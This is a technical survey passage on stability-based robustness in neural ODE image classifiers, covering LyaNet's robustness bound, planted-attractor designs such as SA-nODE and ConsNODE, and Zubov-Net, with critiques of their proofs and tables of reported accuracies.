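The Monte Carlo objective is not in general an upper bound on the loss along trajectories, although the LyaNet appendix presents it as one. A trajectory takes up a negligible part of the cube, so the average over the cube can be small even if the loss along the trajectory is large. If the average is exactly zero, however, then by continuity the pointwise loss is zero everywhere in the cube, including on any trajectory inside it.

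*FxTS-Net* (Luo, Zou and colleagues, 2024) adds random noise to the features extracted from an image, solves the equation with the noisy features, and penalizes violations along the resulting trajectories. It does this because a small change to the input can push a trajectory out of the set of states on which training has imposed stability. The penalty then covers states that disturbed images actually reach, though a random disturbance is usually much milder than one an attacker has chosen.

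### Deriving the robustness bound

Theorem 3 uses the falling loss to derive a robustness guarantee with an explicit bound on the input perturbation, a bound that SODEF's theorem lacks. The method comes from control theory. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues studied systems with partly unknown dynamics in *A Control Lyapunov Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection to State Stability* (2019). They tracked the value of a Lyapunov function, a single number, instead of the full state. In LyaNet, the attack takes the place of the unknown dynamics.

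Let the attacker replace x with x + e, where ‖e‖ ≤ ε, and let z̃(t) be the resulting trajectory. Along it,

dW/dt = ∇W · f(z̃, x, t) + ∇W · [f(z̃, x + e, t) − f(z̃, x, t)].

The first term is the rate that the clean image's equation would produce at the attacked state. If the Lyapunov condition holds there, this term is at most −κW. The second term is the effect of the attack. If the gradient of W has norm at most L_W, and f changes by at most L_f per unit change of the image, this term is at most L_W L_f ε. Writing L for the product L_W L_f, we get

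dW/dt ≤ −κW + Lε.

Now compare W with the solution of the equation

γ′ = −κγ + Lε.

If W starts no higher than γ, it stays no higher, by a standard result called the comparison lemma. The equation is linear, and its solution is

γ(t) = γ(0)e^(−κt) + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κt)).

The first term is what remains of the initial loss, and the second is the loss the attack has added, which grows toward Lε/κ.

Let δ be a number with W(z(0))e^(−κ) ≤ δ, so that δ bounds the clean image's final loss. Starting the comparison at γ(0) = δe^κ gives

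W(z̃(1)) ≤ δ + (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)).

When W is below log 2, the right class has a probability above one half, so no other class can beat it. The attacked image is therefore classified correctly, apart from a possible tie at equality, if

δ ≤ log 2 − (Lε/κ)(1 − e^(−κ)).

This holds for every perturbation within the budget. The last step is conservative when there are many classes, because with ten classes the right one can win with a probability only slightly above 10%.

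### How small must L be?

Take κ = 1, δ = 0.1 and the usual ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031. Then log 2 − δ ≈ 0.593 and 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 0.632, so

L ≤ 0.593 / (0.031 × 0.632) ≈ 30.

Changing every pixel by up to 8/255 may alter the loss's rate of decrease by at most about 0.94.

However, LyaNet as trained cannot reach these values of κ and δ together, because every image starts at the same state. That state assigns a probability of at most 1/10 to at least one of the ten classes, so the initial loss for that class is at least log 10. With κ = 1, δ is then at least 2.30 × e^(−1) ≈ 0.85, which exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, so Theorem 3 gives no guarantee for images of that class, even if L is zero. If the initial scores are equal, this holds for all ten classes, and κ must exceed 1.2 for the theorem to give any guarantee, or 1.9 with a hundred classes.

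The table shows the largest L that Theorem 3 permits at ε = 8/255 for ten classes with equal initial scores.

| κ | Smallest possible δ | Largest permitted L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | none |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 28 |
| 3.14 | 0.10 | 62 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 221 |

A larger κ does not necessarily make the classifier more robust. The easiest way to raise κ is to speed up the equation by replacing f with cf for some c > 1. The loss then falls c times as fast, so κ becomes cκ. But the attack's effect on f also grows by the factor c, so L becomes cL and the ratio L/κ stays the same.

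Speed does help a little at first, because the loss at the starting state fades sooner and δ shrinks. As δ approaches zero, the largest budget that the theorem covers approaches

ε = (κ/L) log 2.

If L/κ is fixed, a ten-class model with κ = 5 is already within 2% of this limit. The reason is that in dz/dt = c(a(x) − z), a larger c brings the state to a(x) sooner, but an attack that changes the sign of a(x) still changes the label.

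To widen the guarantee further, training has to lower L/κ, and the distance between images of different classes limits how low it can go. Suppose a cat image and a dog image are a distance d apart, and consider a state that splits the probability equally between cat and dog. Both losses equal log 2 there, and with no other class involved, whatever lowers one raises the other at the same rate. The cat image's equation must lower the cat loss at a rate of at least κ log 2, while the dog image's equation must raise it at least that fast. The two rates differ by at least 2κ log 2, so L ≥ 2κ log 2 / d. Inserting this into the limit above gives ε ≤ d/2. No classifier can be right about both images at any larger radius, so in principle Theorem 3 can guarantee the largest radius possible. It is doubtful, though, whether a trained network meets the theorem's premises.

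### Is the Lyapunov loss zero where it has to be?

The derivation applies the Lyapunov condition for the clean image at the states that the attacked image visits. Zero loss along the clean trajectory is not enough, as a two-class example shows. Let u be the right class's score minus the other's, so that W = log(1 + e^(−u)), and let every trajectory start at u = 0. Let u*(t) be the path along which W falls exactly at the rate κ = 2. It ends at u*(1) ≈ 2.3, safely on the right side. Now suppose the clean image's equation is

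du/dt = du*/dt + 10(u − u*(t)).

The clean trajectory follows u* exactly, so its Lyapunov loss is zero. An attack that lowers the right-hand side by 0.01 pushes the state slightly below the path, and the factor 10 then magnifies the gap to 0.01(e^10 − 1)/10 ≈ 22 by t = 1. The final value of u is about −20, far on the wrong side. With Lε = 0.01 and δ = 0.094, the formula would limit the final loss to at most 0.098 and guarantee the right label. It fails because the Lyapunov condition does not hold just below the path.

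Monte Carlo training would penalize this equation, but it samples only finitely many states. At 500 samples per image and 120 epochs, it checks 60,000 states for each training image, while the network's weights change. In ten dimensions, a grid with three values per axis has about that many points. In 100 dimensions, a grid with only two values per axis has about 10^30. In *FI-ODE*, a certified extension of LyaNet, Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that uniform sampling may need an intractable number of samples, and that zero loss on a finite sample does not prove the condition holds everywhere.

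The sampled loss may also fail to reach zero. *LyaNet* does not report how often the trained models violate the condition. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a similar penalty on randomly sampled pairs of points, meant to keep a network's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value. After training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated the constraint.

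The premises must also hold for the image under attack. This is normally a test image, but Theorem 2 covers only training images. The guarantee cannot apply to the 17% of clean CIFAR-10 test images that LyaNet misclassifies.

### How large is L in a trained network?

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues assume that f has a finite Lipschitz constant L, as most networks do. They never estimate L, so Theorem 3 doesn't give a numerical radius.

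The simplest upper bound on L is the product of the norms of the network's layers. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports products between 10^12 and 10^23 for deep image classifiers, while the largest values observed on actual data were below 10. Those networks and their losses differ from LyaNet's, so neither figure applies here. But with a gap that wide, nobody can guess whether L is below the 28 or 62 in the table.

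*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) uses better tools to compute upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of 18-layer residual networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For one of these networks, with fully connected layers, the bound is very close to the largest value found by experiment.

One can also bound L from below by searching for the perturbation that changes a network's output most per unit change of the image. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports such measurements for CIFAR-10 classifiers at a radius of 0.031, about 8/255. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same measure, which averages each image's worst ratio over the data. For LyaNet, one would apply the search to ∇W · f. A single ratio above 62 would show that the theorem's global L is too large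 for the table's fourth row, but a low result would not show that L is small enough, since the search may have missed the worst perturbation.

Training can also limit L directly, as Huang and colleagues do in FI-ODE. Their variant without the limit certified no CIFAR-10 images.

### Does the state converge to an equilibrium?

Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues define exponential stability using a function W that satisfies

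σ₁‖z − z*‖ ≤ W(z) ≤ σ₂‖z − z*‖

for some state z* and positive constants σ₁ and σ₂. Such a W is zero at z* and nowhere else, so if W tends to zero, the state must tend to z*. Lemma 1 states that the classification loss has this property.

Ordinary cross-entropy is never zero at finite scores, so the theory uses a truncated loss, max{0, cross-entropy − γ}, with a tiny γ > 0. But the truncated loss is zero throughout the region where the right class has a probability of at least e^(−γ), and this region extends to infinity. If the state space contains two different states from the region, the lower bound fails. If it contains none, W is positive everywhere and the upper bound fails at z*. Lemma 1 can therefore hold only if the state space contains exactly one point of the region.

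The proof's error is to bound the length of the softmax output, a vector of probabilities, by a multiple of ‖z − z*‖. This would make the vector zero at z*, which is impossible because probabilities add up to 1.

The definition's lower bound also fails close to z* for any smooth function, because a smooth function is flat at a minimum in the interior of its domain and so grows more slowly there than any positive multiple of the distance to z*. *Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (Ip, Makrygiorgos and Mesbah, 2024) avoids this when it adapts LyaNet's loss to control physical systems, where the target state z* is known in advance. It squares both norms and uses W = (z − z*)ᵀP(z − z*), where P is a positive definite matrix whose smallest and largest eigenvalues are the two constants.

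On LyaNet's sampling cube, the lemma can be repaired if the state holds the class scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores and reaches its minimum over the cube at a single corner. If γ equals the loss at that corner, the truncated loss is zero only there and grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. Trajectories that satisfy the Lyapunov condition for this loss then converge to the corner if they stay in the cube, which LyaNet's training does not ensure.

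The exponential fall of the loss in Theorem 2 and the bound in Theorem 3 still hold without Lemma 1, since neither derivation needs a unique minimum. They establish convergence to a set of states with low loss, where the state may keep moving. Without truncation, it must keep moving, because the Lyapunov condition requires ∇W · f to be negative everywhere, so f is never zero and there is no equilibrium. If the state holds the class scores, the absolute values of the entries of ∇W sum to 2(1 − p_y), which is at most 2W. At least one entry of f must therefore have an absolute value of at least κ/2, however confident the classifier is. With truncation, f is unconstrained inside the zero-loss region, so the state may rest or circle there, but it cannot leave if the condition holds outside the region.

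Such a set is enough for classification because every state in it gives the right label. Later designs still use functions with a single zero. In FxTS-Net, Luo and colleagues use half the squared distance to a target state, partly because LyaNet's requirements on the loss and output layer limit where LyaNet can be applied. They find the target by taking a few gradient steps from the trajectory's endpoint to lower the classification loss. Huang and colleagues restrict the state to probability vectors and use one minus the difference between the right class's probability and the highest probability among the other classes. This function is zero only when the right class has probability 1, and it equals 1 exactly on the decision boundary.

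## Can the attractors be fixed before training?

SODEF and LyaNet encourage stability with penalties, so how well their conditions hold depends on how training goes. Physicists at the University of Florence and their colleagues instead write one equilibrium per class into the equation before training. Training adjusts only the rest of the equation, and an image is assigned the class of the equilibrium its trajectory reaches. The physicists call an asymptotically stable equilibrium an attractor, and one placed in advance a planted attractor.

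### SA-nODE: one pattern per class

Marino, Buffoni and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Attractors for Neural networks classification via Ordinary Differential Equations (SA-nODE)*, use the image itself as the starting state. Each of its N pixels is a node whose value z_i follows

dz_i/dt = −4γ(z_i² − a²)z_i + (1/√N) Σ_j M_ij z_j.

The first term comes from a double-well potential, γ(z_i² − a²)², which has minima at ±a and a local maximum at 0. On its own, this term moves each pixel's value toward one of the two minima. With γ = 1/4 and a = 1, the term is z − z³, the one-dimensional example from earlier. The second term couples the pixels through a matrix M.

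Without the coupling, all 2^N patterns with entries a or −a would be stable. To select one for each of K classes, Marino and colleagues choose patterns φ₁, …, φ_K and build M so that Mφ_k = 0. Both terms then vanish at φ_k, so it is an equilibrium. They construct M as ΦΛΦ⁻¹, where the columns of Φ are the eigenvectors of M and the diagonal matrix Λ holds its eigenvalues. The first K columns of Φ are the chosen patterns, with eigenvalue zero, and these columns and eigenvalues stay fixed during training.

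For a small deviation u from φ_k,

du/dt ≈ −8γa²u + Mu/√N,

so φ_k is exponentially stable if every eigenvalue λ of M satisfies

λ < 8γa²√N.

Training changes γ and the remaining eigenvectors and eigenvalues, but keeps the eigenvalues below this bound. The loss is the squared distance between the state at time T and the pattern for the correct class. For MNIST, N = 784, a = 0.5 and γ starts at 0.4, which gives an initial bound of 22.4. The trainable eigenvalues start around −5.

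The class attractors therefore exist and are stable at every step of training. But the patterns are arbitrary and don't resemble the images, so an image starts far from its attractor. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a black pixel starts on the ridge, 0.5 from either valley. The Jacobian is the same matrix at every φ_k, so it can't be used to tell which classes have large basins.

The bound on λ allows very small basins, as a case with two pixels shows. Let (0.5, 0.5) be the only planted pattern, and let the other eigenvector of M be (1, −1). If the eigenvalue of (1, −1) is zero, the nearest other equilibria are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), at a distance of 0.5. If the eigenvalue is at 98% of the bound, another equilibrium lies near (0.53, 0.46), only 0.05 from the planted pattern. The planted pattern passes the stability test in both cases, but in the second its basin cannot contain a ball around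 it with a radius above 0.05.

### Attractors that belong to no class

A spurious attractor is a stable state that is not assigned to any class. SA-nODE always has some, because the right-hand side of its ODE changes sign when z does. For each planted attractor φ_k, −φ_k is therefore also an equilibrium, and it is just as stable because it has the same Jacobian. A model with ten planted digits has at least ten spurious attractors.

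On MNIST, 9,776 of the 10,000 test images reached the right pattern exactly, and another 30 matched it in at least 95% of the pixels. The other 194 counted as errors. One ended in a blend of the patterns for three and seven, which may be a spurious attractor.

A trajectory might also never come to rest. *Engineered Ordinary Differential Equations as Classification Algorithm (EODECA)* (Marino, Buffoni et al., 2023), an earlier account of the same design, defines an energy equal to the potential minus zᵀMz/(2√N). If M is symmetric, this energy falls along every trajectory until the state stops moving. But the construction does not make M symmetric, and without symmetry the energy can rise and the state can cycle forever.

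Later designs replace the double well with a firing-rate equation from neuroscience,

dz_i/dt = −z_i + β Σ_j M_ij g(z_j), with g(z) = z²/(c + z²).

Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, planted attractors in this equation and added noise to its dynamics. Gagliani, Pacifico and colleagues (2025), in *Train Stochastic Non Linear Coupled ODEs to Classify and Generate*, gave a method for planting attractors in a broader family of equations and counted the unintended equilibria that the method creates.

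The nodes form ten blocks, one for each class. In the attractor for class k, every node in block k has the value a₊ ≈ 0.85 and all other nodes are at zero. But a block is also at rest if all its nodes equal a₋ ≈ 0.15, and each block can take any of the three values (0, a₋ or a₊) independently of the others. This gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 equilibria, of which only ten are the planted attractors, and training may create more.

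Gagliani and colleagues prove that a state with a whole block at a₋ is unstable, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states that could be stable. The state with every node at zero is always stable because the slope of g is zero there, which makes the Jacobian minus the identity matrix for any trained M. An all-black image starts at this state and never leaves it. The stability of combinations of two or more blocks depends on the trained M.

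One remedy is to set a single node in each planted block to a₋ instead of a₊, which reduces the count from 3¹⁰ to 2¹⁰. Another is to use the combinations as class labels. Four planted patterns have 16 combinations, enough for ten digits, and Gagliani and colleagues show a digit whose trajectory settles at the sum of two patterns.

### Planting attractors in a general neural ODE

SA-nODE's fixed form might not be able to express the dynamics that a task needs. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*, therefore plant equilibria in an ordinary neural ODE with one hidden layer,

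dz/dt = −z + Pσ(Bz + b) + d,

where σ is an activation function applied to each entry. They call the design ConsNODE. A target z̄_k is an equilibrium if

P s_k = z̄_k − d, with s_k = σ(Bz̄_k + b).

For given B, b and d, this is a linear equation in P. Put the vectors s_k side by side in a matrix S, and the vectors z̄_k − d in a matrix Y. If the s_k are linearly independent, the solutions are exactly

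P = YS⁺ + W(I − SS⁺),

where S⁺ is the pseudoinverse of S and W is any matrix of the right size. The factor I − SS⁺ sends every s_k to zero, so W changes the equation elsewhere but not at the targets. Training adjusts W, B, b and d and recomputes P at every step, and the targets remain equilibria up to rounding error.

A companion paper, *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues, 2026), proves that planting does not limit what the network can learn, provided the hidden layer may be as wide as necessary. On any compact region, a planted network can come within any ε > 0 of any continuous right-hand side F that vanishes at the targets. The activation can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

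The proof approximates F first and then corrects the approximation at the targets. Suitable hidden units combine into functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_C, one per target, such that ℓ_k equals 1 at target k and 0 at the others. Let Λ be the largest value that Σ|ℓ_k| takes in the region. By the classical approximation theorem for neural networks, some network G stays within δ = ε/(1 + Λ) of F. Then

H(z) = G(z) − Σ_k G(z̄_k) ℓ_k(z)

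is zero at every target. Since F is zero there, each G(z̄_k) is shorter than δ, and the correction is at most δΛ. H is therefore within δ(1 + Λ) = ε of F. The terms −z and d in ConsNODE change only the values the network has to match at the targets, and the same argument covers them.

The theorem covers the values of the right-hand side but not its slopes, so it does not guarantee that the targets are stable. For example, F(z) = −z has a stable target at 0. The function −z + ε sin(2z/ε) is also zero at 0 and stays within ε of F, but its slope at 0 is +1, so the target is unstable. The damage is small here because the state comes to rest less than ε away from the target. Still, stability in ConsNODE has to come from training, as it does in the firing-rate models.

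Training with the classification loss alone usually makes the targets stable. Pacifico and colleagues started one network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale photographs of clothing, with positive real parts for all 7,840 eigenvalues at its ten targets. After 80 epochs with only the classification loss, all the real parts were negative, probably because an unstable target repels the trajectories that the loss tries to bring there. But when they placed the targets very far from the data, some stayed unstable. An image's trajectory could pass close enough to such a target to get the right label at time T, and accuracy fell when they ran the equation five times as long.

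### When trajectories cannot reach their target

Training can also create a spurious attractor because trajectories cannot reach the planted one. Pacifico and colleagues trained ConsNODE on points in the plane, with one class filling a disk and the other a ring around it. Both targets lay outside the ring. Trajectories cannot cross, so the ring keeps enclosing the disk, and if the whole ring shrinks toward its target, the disk must move there too.

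In all six training runs, no test point from the disk ended within 0.3 of its target. In the run shown in detail, an unplanted attractor inside the disk had captured them. Accuracy was still 93.4%, because ConsNODE assigns the label of the nearest target, and the disk's target happened to be the one nearest the unplanted attractor. Moving the disk's target farther away, so that it was no longer the nearest, reduced accuracy to 77.6%.

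Adding a third coordinate, set to zero for every starting point, solved the problem. The disk could now pass underneath the ring, 94% of its points ended within 0.3 of their target, and accuracy with the original targets rose to 99.5%. High accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that images reach the planted attractors.

### Accuracy and resistance to noise

On clean images, these classifiers do about as well as simple networks.

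| Design | Stability of the class attractors | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-nODE | enforced during training | 98.06% | 88.21% | – |
| Firing-rate model, Chicchi and colleagues | checked after training | 97.2–98.0% | – | – |
| Firing-rate model, Gagliani and colleagues | checked after training | 98.6–99.1% | – | – |
| ConsNODE | checked after training | – | 89.2% | 84.4% |

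The EODECA paper reports that an ordinary fully connected network reaches 98.23% accuracy on MNIST and 89.36% on Fashion-MNIST. Networks with as many parameters as ConsNODE reached 89.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.7% on CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, ConsNODE receives features from a convolutional network, while the other results in the table start from raw pixels. *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (Marino, Buffoni and colleagues, 2024) plants attractors in a model of interacting brain regions. The paper also applies this model to photographs of flowers and, combined with a language model, to film reviews.

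Chicchi et al. and Gagliani et al. both refer to resistance to "adversarial attacks", but they test only random noise and standard image corruptions. For SA-nODE, Marino et al. replaced random pixels in 7×7 images of letters. A model trained with 30% of the pixels replaced handled the same amount at test time. At 60%, many images still reached the right pattern, but the rest ended far from it, as expected if the noise had pushed them into another basin.

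They also added noise to the letter A along the eigenvectors of M. In the best model, strong noise along almost 70% of these directions at once had little effect on the final state. This is encouraging for random noise, but an attacker would perturb the input along the remaining directions.

Gagliani and colleagues tested their models on MNIST digits corrupted with Gaussian noise. The model trained without noise in its equation was 98.6% accurate on clean digits, but 28.0% accurate when the pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16.3% at 0.8. Adding noise to the equation during training, and letting the model learn how that noise is correlated between nodes, raised accuracy at these two levels to 80.0% and 51.0%. The gain remains when the equation's noise is switched off after training, so it comes from the trained M. Since the attractors are set in the same way with and without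 noise, the gain must come from how training shaped the rest of the dynamics.

Even 80% accuracy under such noise is little evidence of robustness to attacks. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 14 on a 784-pixel image, but its component along any single direction is typically about 0.5. If the boundary of the basin is flat and 0.5 away from the image, the noise crosses it in 16% of cases, while an attacker who knows the direction can always cross it with a change of length 0.5.

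### Stable attractors, wrong basins

Some errors remain even when the attractors are stable and the equation runs for a long time. Pacifico and colleagues trained ConsNODE on two spirals that wind twice around each other. Both planted attractors were strongly stable, but test accuracy was 93.9% at the training time of T = 2.4 and still 93.85% at t = 30. Running the equation longer did not correct the remaining 6% of points because they had started in the wrong basin.

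In the companion paper, Pacifico and colleagues compared planting with softer methods on a known equation for two competing species, which has two stable equilibria. The planted network reproduced the equation with less than a fifth of the error of the same network without planting. A penalty on the equilibria, similar to SODEF's, increased the overall error. They then followed 500 starting points in models trained to convergence. Every model, planted or not, sent each point toward the correct equilibrium, but planting made the end points more accurate.

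## Can basins of attraction be trained to match decision regions?

A stable attractor does not help a point that starts in the wrong basin, as in ConsNODE's spiral test. Luo and colleagues designed Zubov-Net, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026, to train the shape of the basins. It relies on Zubov's theorem, which describes a whole basin with one equation. Zubov-Net's guarantees assume that the network satisfies this equation exactly, which is impossible with more than one class. Another design from 2026 satisfies a version of the equation exactly, but so far only for a single equilibrium.

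### Two boundaries that need not coincide

In SODEF, a linear final layer assigns the label, so the decision regions in the state space have flat boundaries. The differential equation's basins of attraction usually have curved boundaries. SODEF's stability penalties don't involve the final layer, so they don't train the two sets of boundaries to match.

In the earlier example, dz/dt = z − z³, the border between the basins is at 0, but the final layer might learn to output "cat" only above 0.5. At T = 1, every state that started between 0 and 0.21 is still below 0.5, so the classifier outputs "dog" even though the state is moving toward the cat equilibrium. At T = 5, this happens only for starting points between 0 and 0.004. The mismatch therefore matters most when the equation runs for a short time, provided that each equilibrium is on the correct side of the final layer's boundary.

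Luo and colleagues consider the mismatch between basins of attraction and decision regions a direct cause of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In Zubov-Net, the same functions define the decision regions and the intended basins, and a training loss pushes the true basins toward the intended ones.

### Zubov's theorem

A Lyapunov function normally gives only an inner estimate of a basin. Zubov's theorem, from the middle of the twentieth century, gives the exact basin. Let z* be an asymptotically stable equilibrium of dz/dt = f(z), and let Ω be an open set that contains it. In the form used by Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, the theorem states that Ω is the basin of z* if and only if there are continuous functions W and Φ on Ω such that:

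- W is 0 at z* and strictly between 0 and 1 elsewhere in Ω.
- Φ is 0 at z* and positive elsewhere.
- Outside any small ball around z*, both functions stay above some positive value.
- W tends to 1 at the boundary of Ω.
- Along every trajectory, dW/dt = −Φ(1 − W).

The last condition is Zubov's equation. With K = 1 − W, it becomes dK/dt = ΦK. If K starts above 0, it keeps growing, so the state can never reach the boundary, where K = 0. As K grows, W falls and the state approaches z*.

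Conversely, every basin has such a W. Let V(z) be the squared distance to z*, integrated over all future time along the trajectory from z. If z* is exponentially stable, this integral is finite for every state that converges to z* and infinite for every other state. Setting W = 1 − e^(−V) maps the range from 0 to infinity onto the range from 0 to 1, so W is below 1 on the basin and equals 1 everywhere else.

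### A case to solve by hand

Liu and colleagues work through the equation

dz/dt = −z + z³,

which is the earlier example with its sign reversed. Now 0 is the stable equilibrium, and −1 and 1 are unstable. The integral V must fall at the rate z² along trajectories, so

V′(z)(−z + z³) = −z², and hence V′(z) = z/(1 − z²).

With V(0) = 0, this gives V = −½ ln(1 − z²), which goes to infinity at ±1. Any function 1 − e^(−αV) with α > 0 meets Zubov's conditions, and α = 2 gives the simplest one, W = z². We can check it directly:

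dW/dt = 2z(−z + z³) = −2z²(1 − z²) = −Φ(1 − W), with Φ = 2z².

The set where W < 1 is the interval (−1, 1), which is the exact basin.

If we guess the basin incorrectly by using W = kz², which would make the basin the interval |z| < 1/√k, and keep Φ = 2z², the two sides of Zubov's equation differ by 2(1 − k)z². This difference is zero for all z only if k = 1. It has one sign when the guessed basin is too large and the opposite sign when it is too small. An ordinary Lyapunov condition, dW/dt < 0, detects only a guess that is too large. Zubov's equation is therefore attractive as a training loss, since it penalizes errors in both directions.

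### How Zubov-Net works

In Zubov-Net, a ResNet-18 extracts the features and a neural ODE evolves them. Each class i has an intended equilibrium c_i and a learned function

V_i(z) = σ(g(z − c_i, c_i) − g(0, c_i)) + δ‖z − c_i‖²,

where σ is zero for negative inputs and convex and non-decreasing overall, and δ = 0.5. The network g is convex in its first input, because the weights that carry this input from layer to layer are non-negative and the activation functions are convex and non-decreasing. Its second input is the equilibrium, so one network serves all the classes. V_i is therefore zero at c_i, and it increases along every straight line leading away from there.

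Luo and colleagues then set W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i) and define the intended basin of class i as the set where W_i < 1. The same functions produce the class probabilities,

p_i = (1/W_i − α) / Σ_j (1/W_j − α),

evaluated at the final state, with a margin parameter α between 0 and 1. The class with the smallest W_i wins. With two classes, W₁ = 0.2 and W₂ = 0.9, the first class gets a probability of 82% for α = 0 and 95% for α = 0.9.

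Convexity limits the shapes that the regions can take, since every set where V_i is below some value must be convex. Luo and colleagues defend this choice with Proposition 2, which concerns N points of one class and M of another, all drawn uniformly from a cube in d dimensions. The probability that a convex set separates the first class from the second is at least

(1 − ((N − 1)/(N + 1))^d)^M,

and it is 1 once d exceeds N. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images in a class and 45,000 outside it, the formula gives practically zero at 640 dimensions, and certainty requires 5,001. The formula is loose, because its proof counts only separations along single coordinates. Trained features also cluster by class, so convex regions may work well in practice, but the proposition does not establish it.

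### The three losses

The consistency loss measures how far each W_i is from solving Zubov's equation. At a state z, it is

(∇W_i · f(z) + Φ_i(z)(1 − W_i(z)))²,

and the full loss takes the largest value over the intended basin and adds these up over the classes. Finding the largest value exactly is infeasible, so training searches for it, taking five gradient steps from states on the training image's trajectory.

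The classification loss is the cross-entropy of the probabilities p_i. Luo and colleagues also keep an ordinary linear layer during training and weight its cross-entropy at 1.5, compared with 1 for the Lyapunov classifier's. The separate boundary they set out to remove therefore still strongly influences training.

The separation loss keeps the regions apart by raising the other classes' V at points on the boundary of one class's region. An algorithm finds these points by starting at the equilibrium c_i and moving outward in many directions at once, mostly toward the other equilibria. Whenever it passes the chosen value of W_i, it halves its step and turns back. This bisection works because V_i increases along every ray from c_i.

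### Propositions 3 to 5

Three propositions describe a network whose consistency loss is exactly zero:

- Proposition 3: the union of the intended basins equals the set of all states that converge to one of the class equilibria if and only if some choice of weights gives zero loss.
- Proposition 4: if the loss is zero, the intended basins of different classes do not overlap.
- Proposition 5: if the loss is zero and the final state of an image is in the intended basin of its class, then the whole trajectory was in that basin.

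The proof of Proposition 5 uses K = 1 − W again. Since K grows exponentially along the trajectory, its value at any earlier time is its final value times a positive factor, so if K is positive at time T, it was positive throughout. Another proposition gives a robustness radius in input space, also assuming zero loss.

### The loss cannot be zero

With two or more classes, no network of this form has zero consistency loss. Because g always outputs a finite number, V_i is finite at every state and W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i) is always below 1. The intended basin of every class is therefore the entire state space. But Proposition 4 requires these basins not to overlap, so its premise can never hold.

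The conflict is clearest at another class's equilibrium. If the loss for class j is zero, then f is zero at c_j. The consistency error of class i at that point is Φ_i(c_j)e^(−V_i(c_j)), which is positive because Zubov's equation for class i requires the state to move toward c_i.

In their experiments, Luo and colleagues use a different Φ, the squared distance to the nearest class equilibrium. This Φ is zero at c_j, which removes the error at that point, but the loss still cannot reach zero. If it did, V_i would decrease along every trajectory that converges to c_j, so c_j would be a local minimum of V_i. But V_i is convex, so any local minimum must also be a global minimum, and c_j is not one because V_i is positive there and zero at c_i.

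Could a small loss be nearly as good? Inserting W_i = 1 − e^(−V_i) into the consistency error turns it into

e^(−V_i) (∇V_i · f + Φ_i).

The factor e^(−V_i) gives errors less weight as V_i increases, and V_i is large far from the equilibrium, where the boundaries between basins are. At V_i = 5, the squared error is multiplied by 0.00005.

As a result, the loss can approach zero without bringing the regions any closer to the basins. Suppose two classes have equilibria 2 apart, and f(z) = −(z − c)/(2s) pulls each state z toward the nearer equilibrium, c. The basins then meet halfway, at a distance of 1 from each equilibrium. Take V_i = s‖z − c_i‖² and Φ_i = ‖z − c_i‖². Each class satisfies Zubov's equation exactly on its own side of the border, and for s = 5 the squared error on the other side is never above about 0.0002. A larger s reduces this error further but also weakens the pull, which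 at s = 5 shrinks a perturbation by only 10% per unit of time. The classification loss discourages such slow dynamics because it is lower when the final state is closer to the equilibrium.

### Regions at a level below 1

Because W_i never reaches 1, the boundary algorithm has to search for a level ρ < 1. Training therefore separates the sets where W_i < ρ, or equivalently V_i < −ln(1 − ρ). These sets are bounded and convex, and they can be disjoint. With δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.99, each lies within about 3 units of its equilibrium.

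If Zubov's equation holds throughout the smaller region W_i ≤ ρ, then W_i is an ordinary Lyapunov function there, so the region lies inside the true basin and the regions of different classes cannot overlap. But this is only the usual inner estimate, which requires only the inequality dW_i/dt < 0. It does not give the exact match between region and basin that was the reason for using Zubov's theorem. In the example with two equilibria, the region for ρ = 0.99 has a radius of 0.96 at s = 5 but only 0.21 at s = 100, although the basins are the same.

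Proposition 5 also fails. In the case solved by hand, W = z², so the level ρ = 0.25 gives the region |z| < 0.5. A trajectory that starts at 0.6 enters this region as it approaches 0, so a trajectory can end inside the region without having started there.

A different choice of W could avoid the problem. Liu and colleagues extend W beyond the basin by setting it to 1 there, and include a loss term that pushes their network toward this value. Zubov-Net has no such term, and it could not reach 1 with a finite V_i anyway.

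### What training achieved

On CIFAR-10, the consistency loss leveled off at around 0.03. If this is the squared error at a state, the error is about 0.17, and W_i is guaranteed to decrease only where Φ_i(1 − W_i) exceeds 0.17. Since V_i is at least 0.5‖z − c_i‖², that condition cannot hold at distances greater than about 2.75 from c_i, whatever the rest of the network has learned. Beyond that distance, a loss of 0.03 does not rule out states moving away from the equilibrium.

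The extra losses improve accuracy somewhat. The table gives Luo and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, and its noise column averages five kinds of image corruption: Gaussian noise, glass distortion, shot noise, speckle noise and motion blur.

| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural ODE | 91.5% | 71.4% |
| Zubov-Net, classification losses only | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Zubov-Net without separation loss | 90.7% | 73.9% |
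| Zubov-Net without consistency loss | 91.1% | 74.0% |
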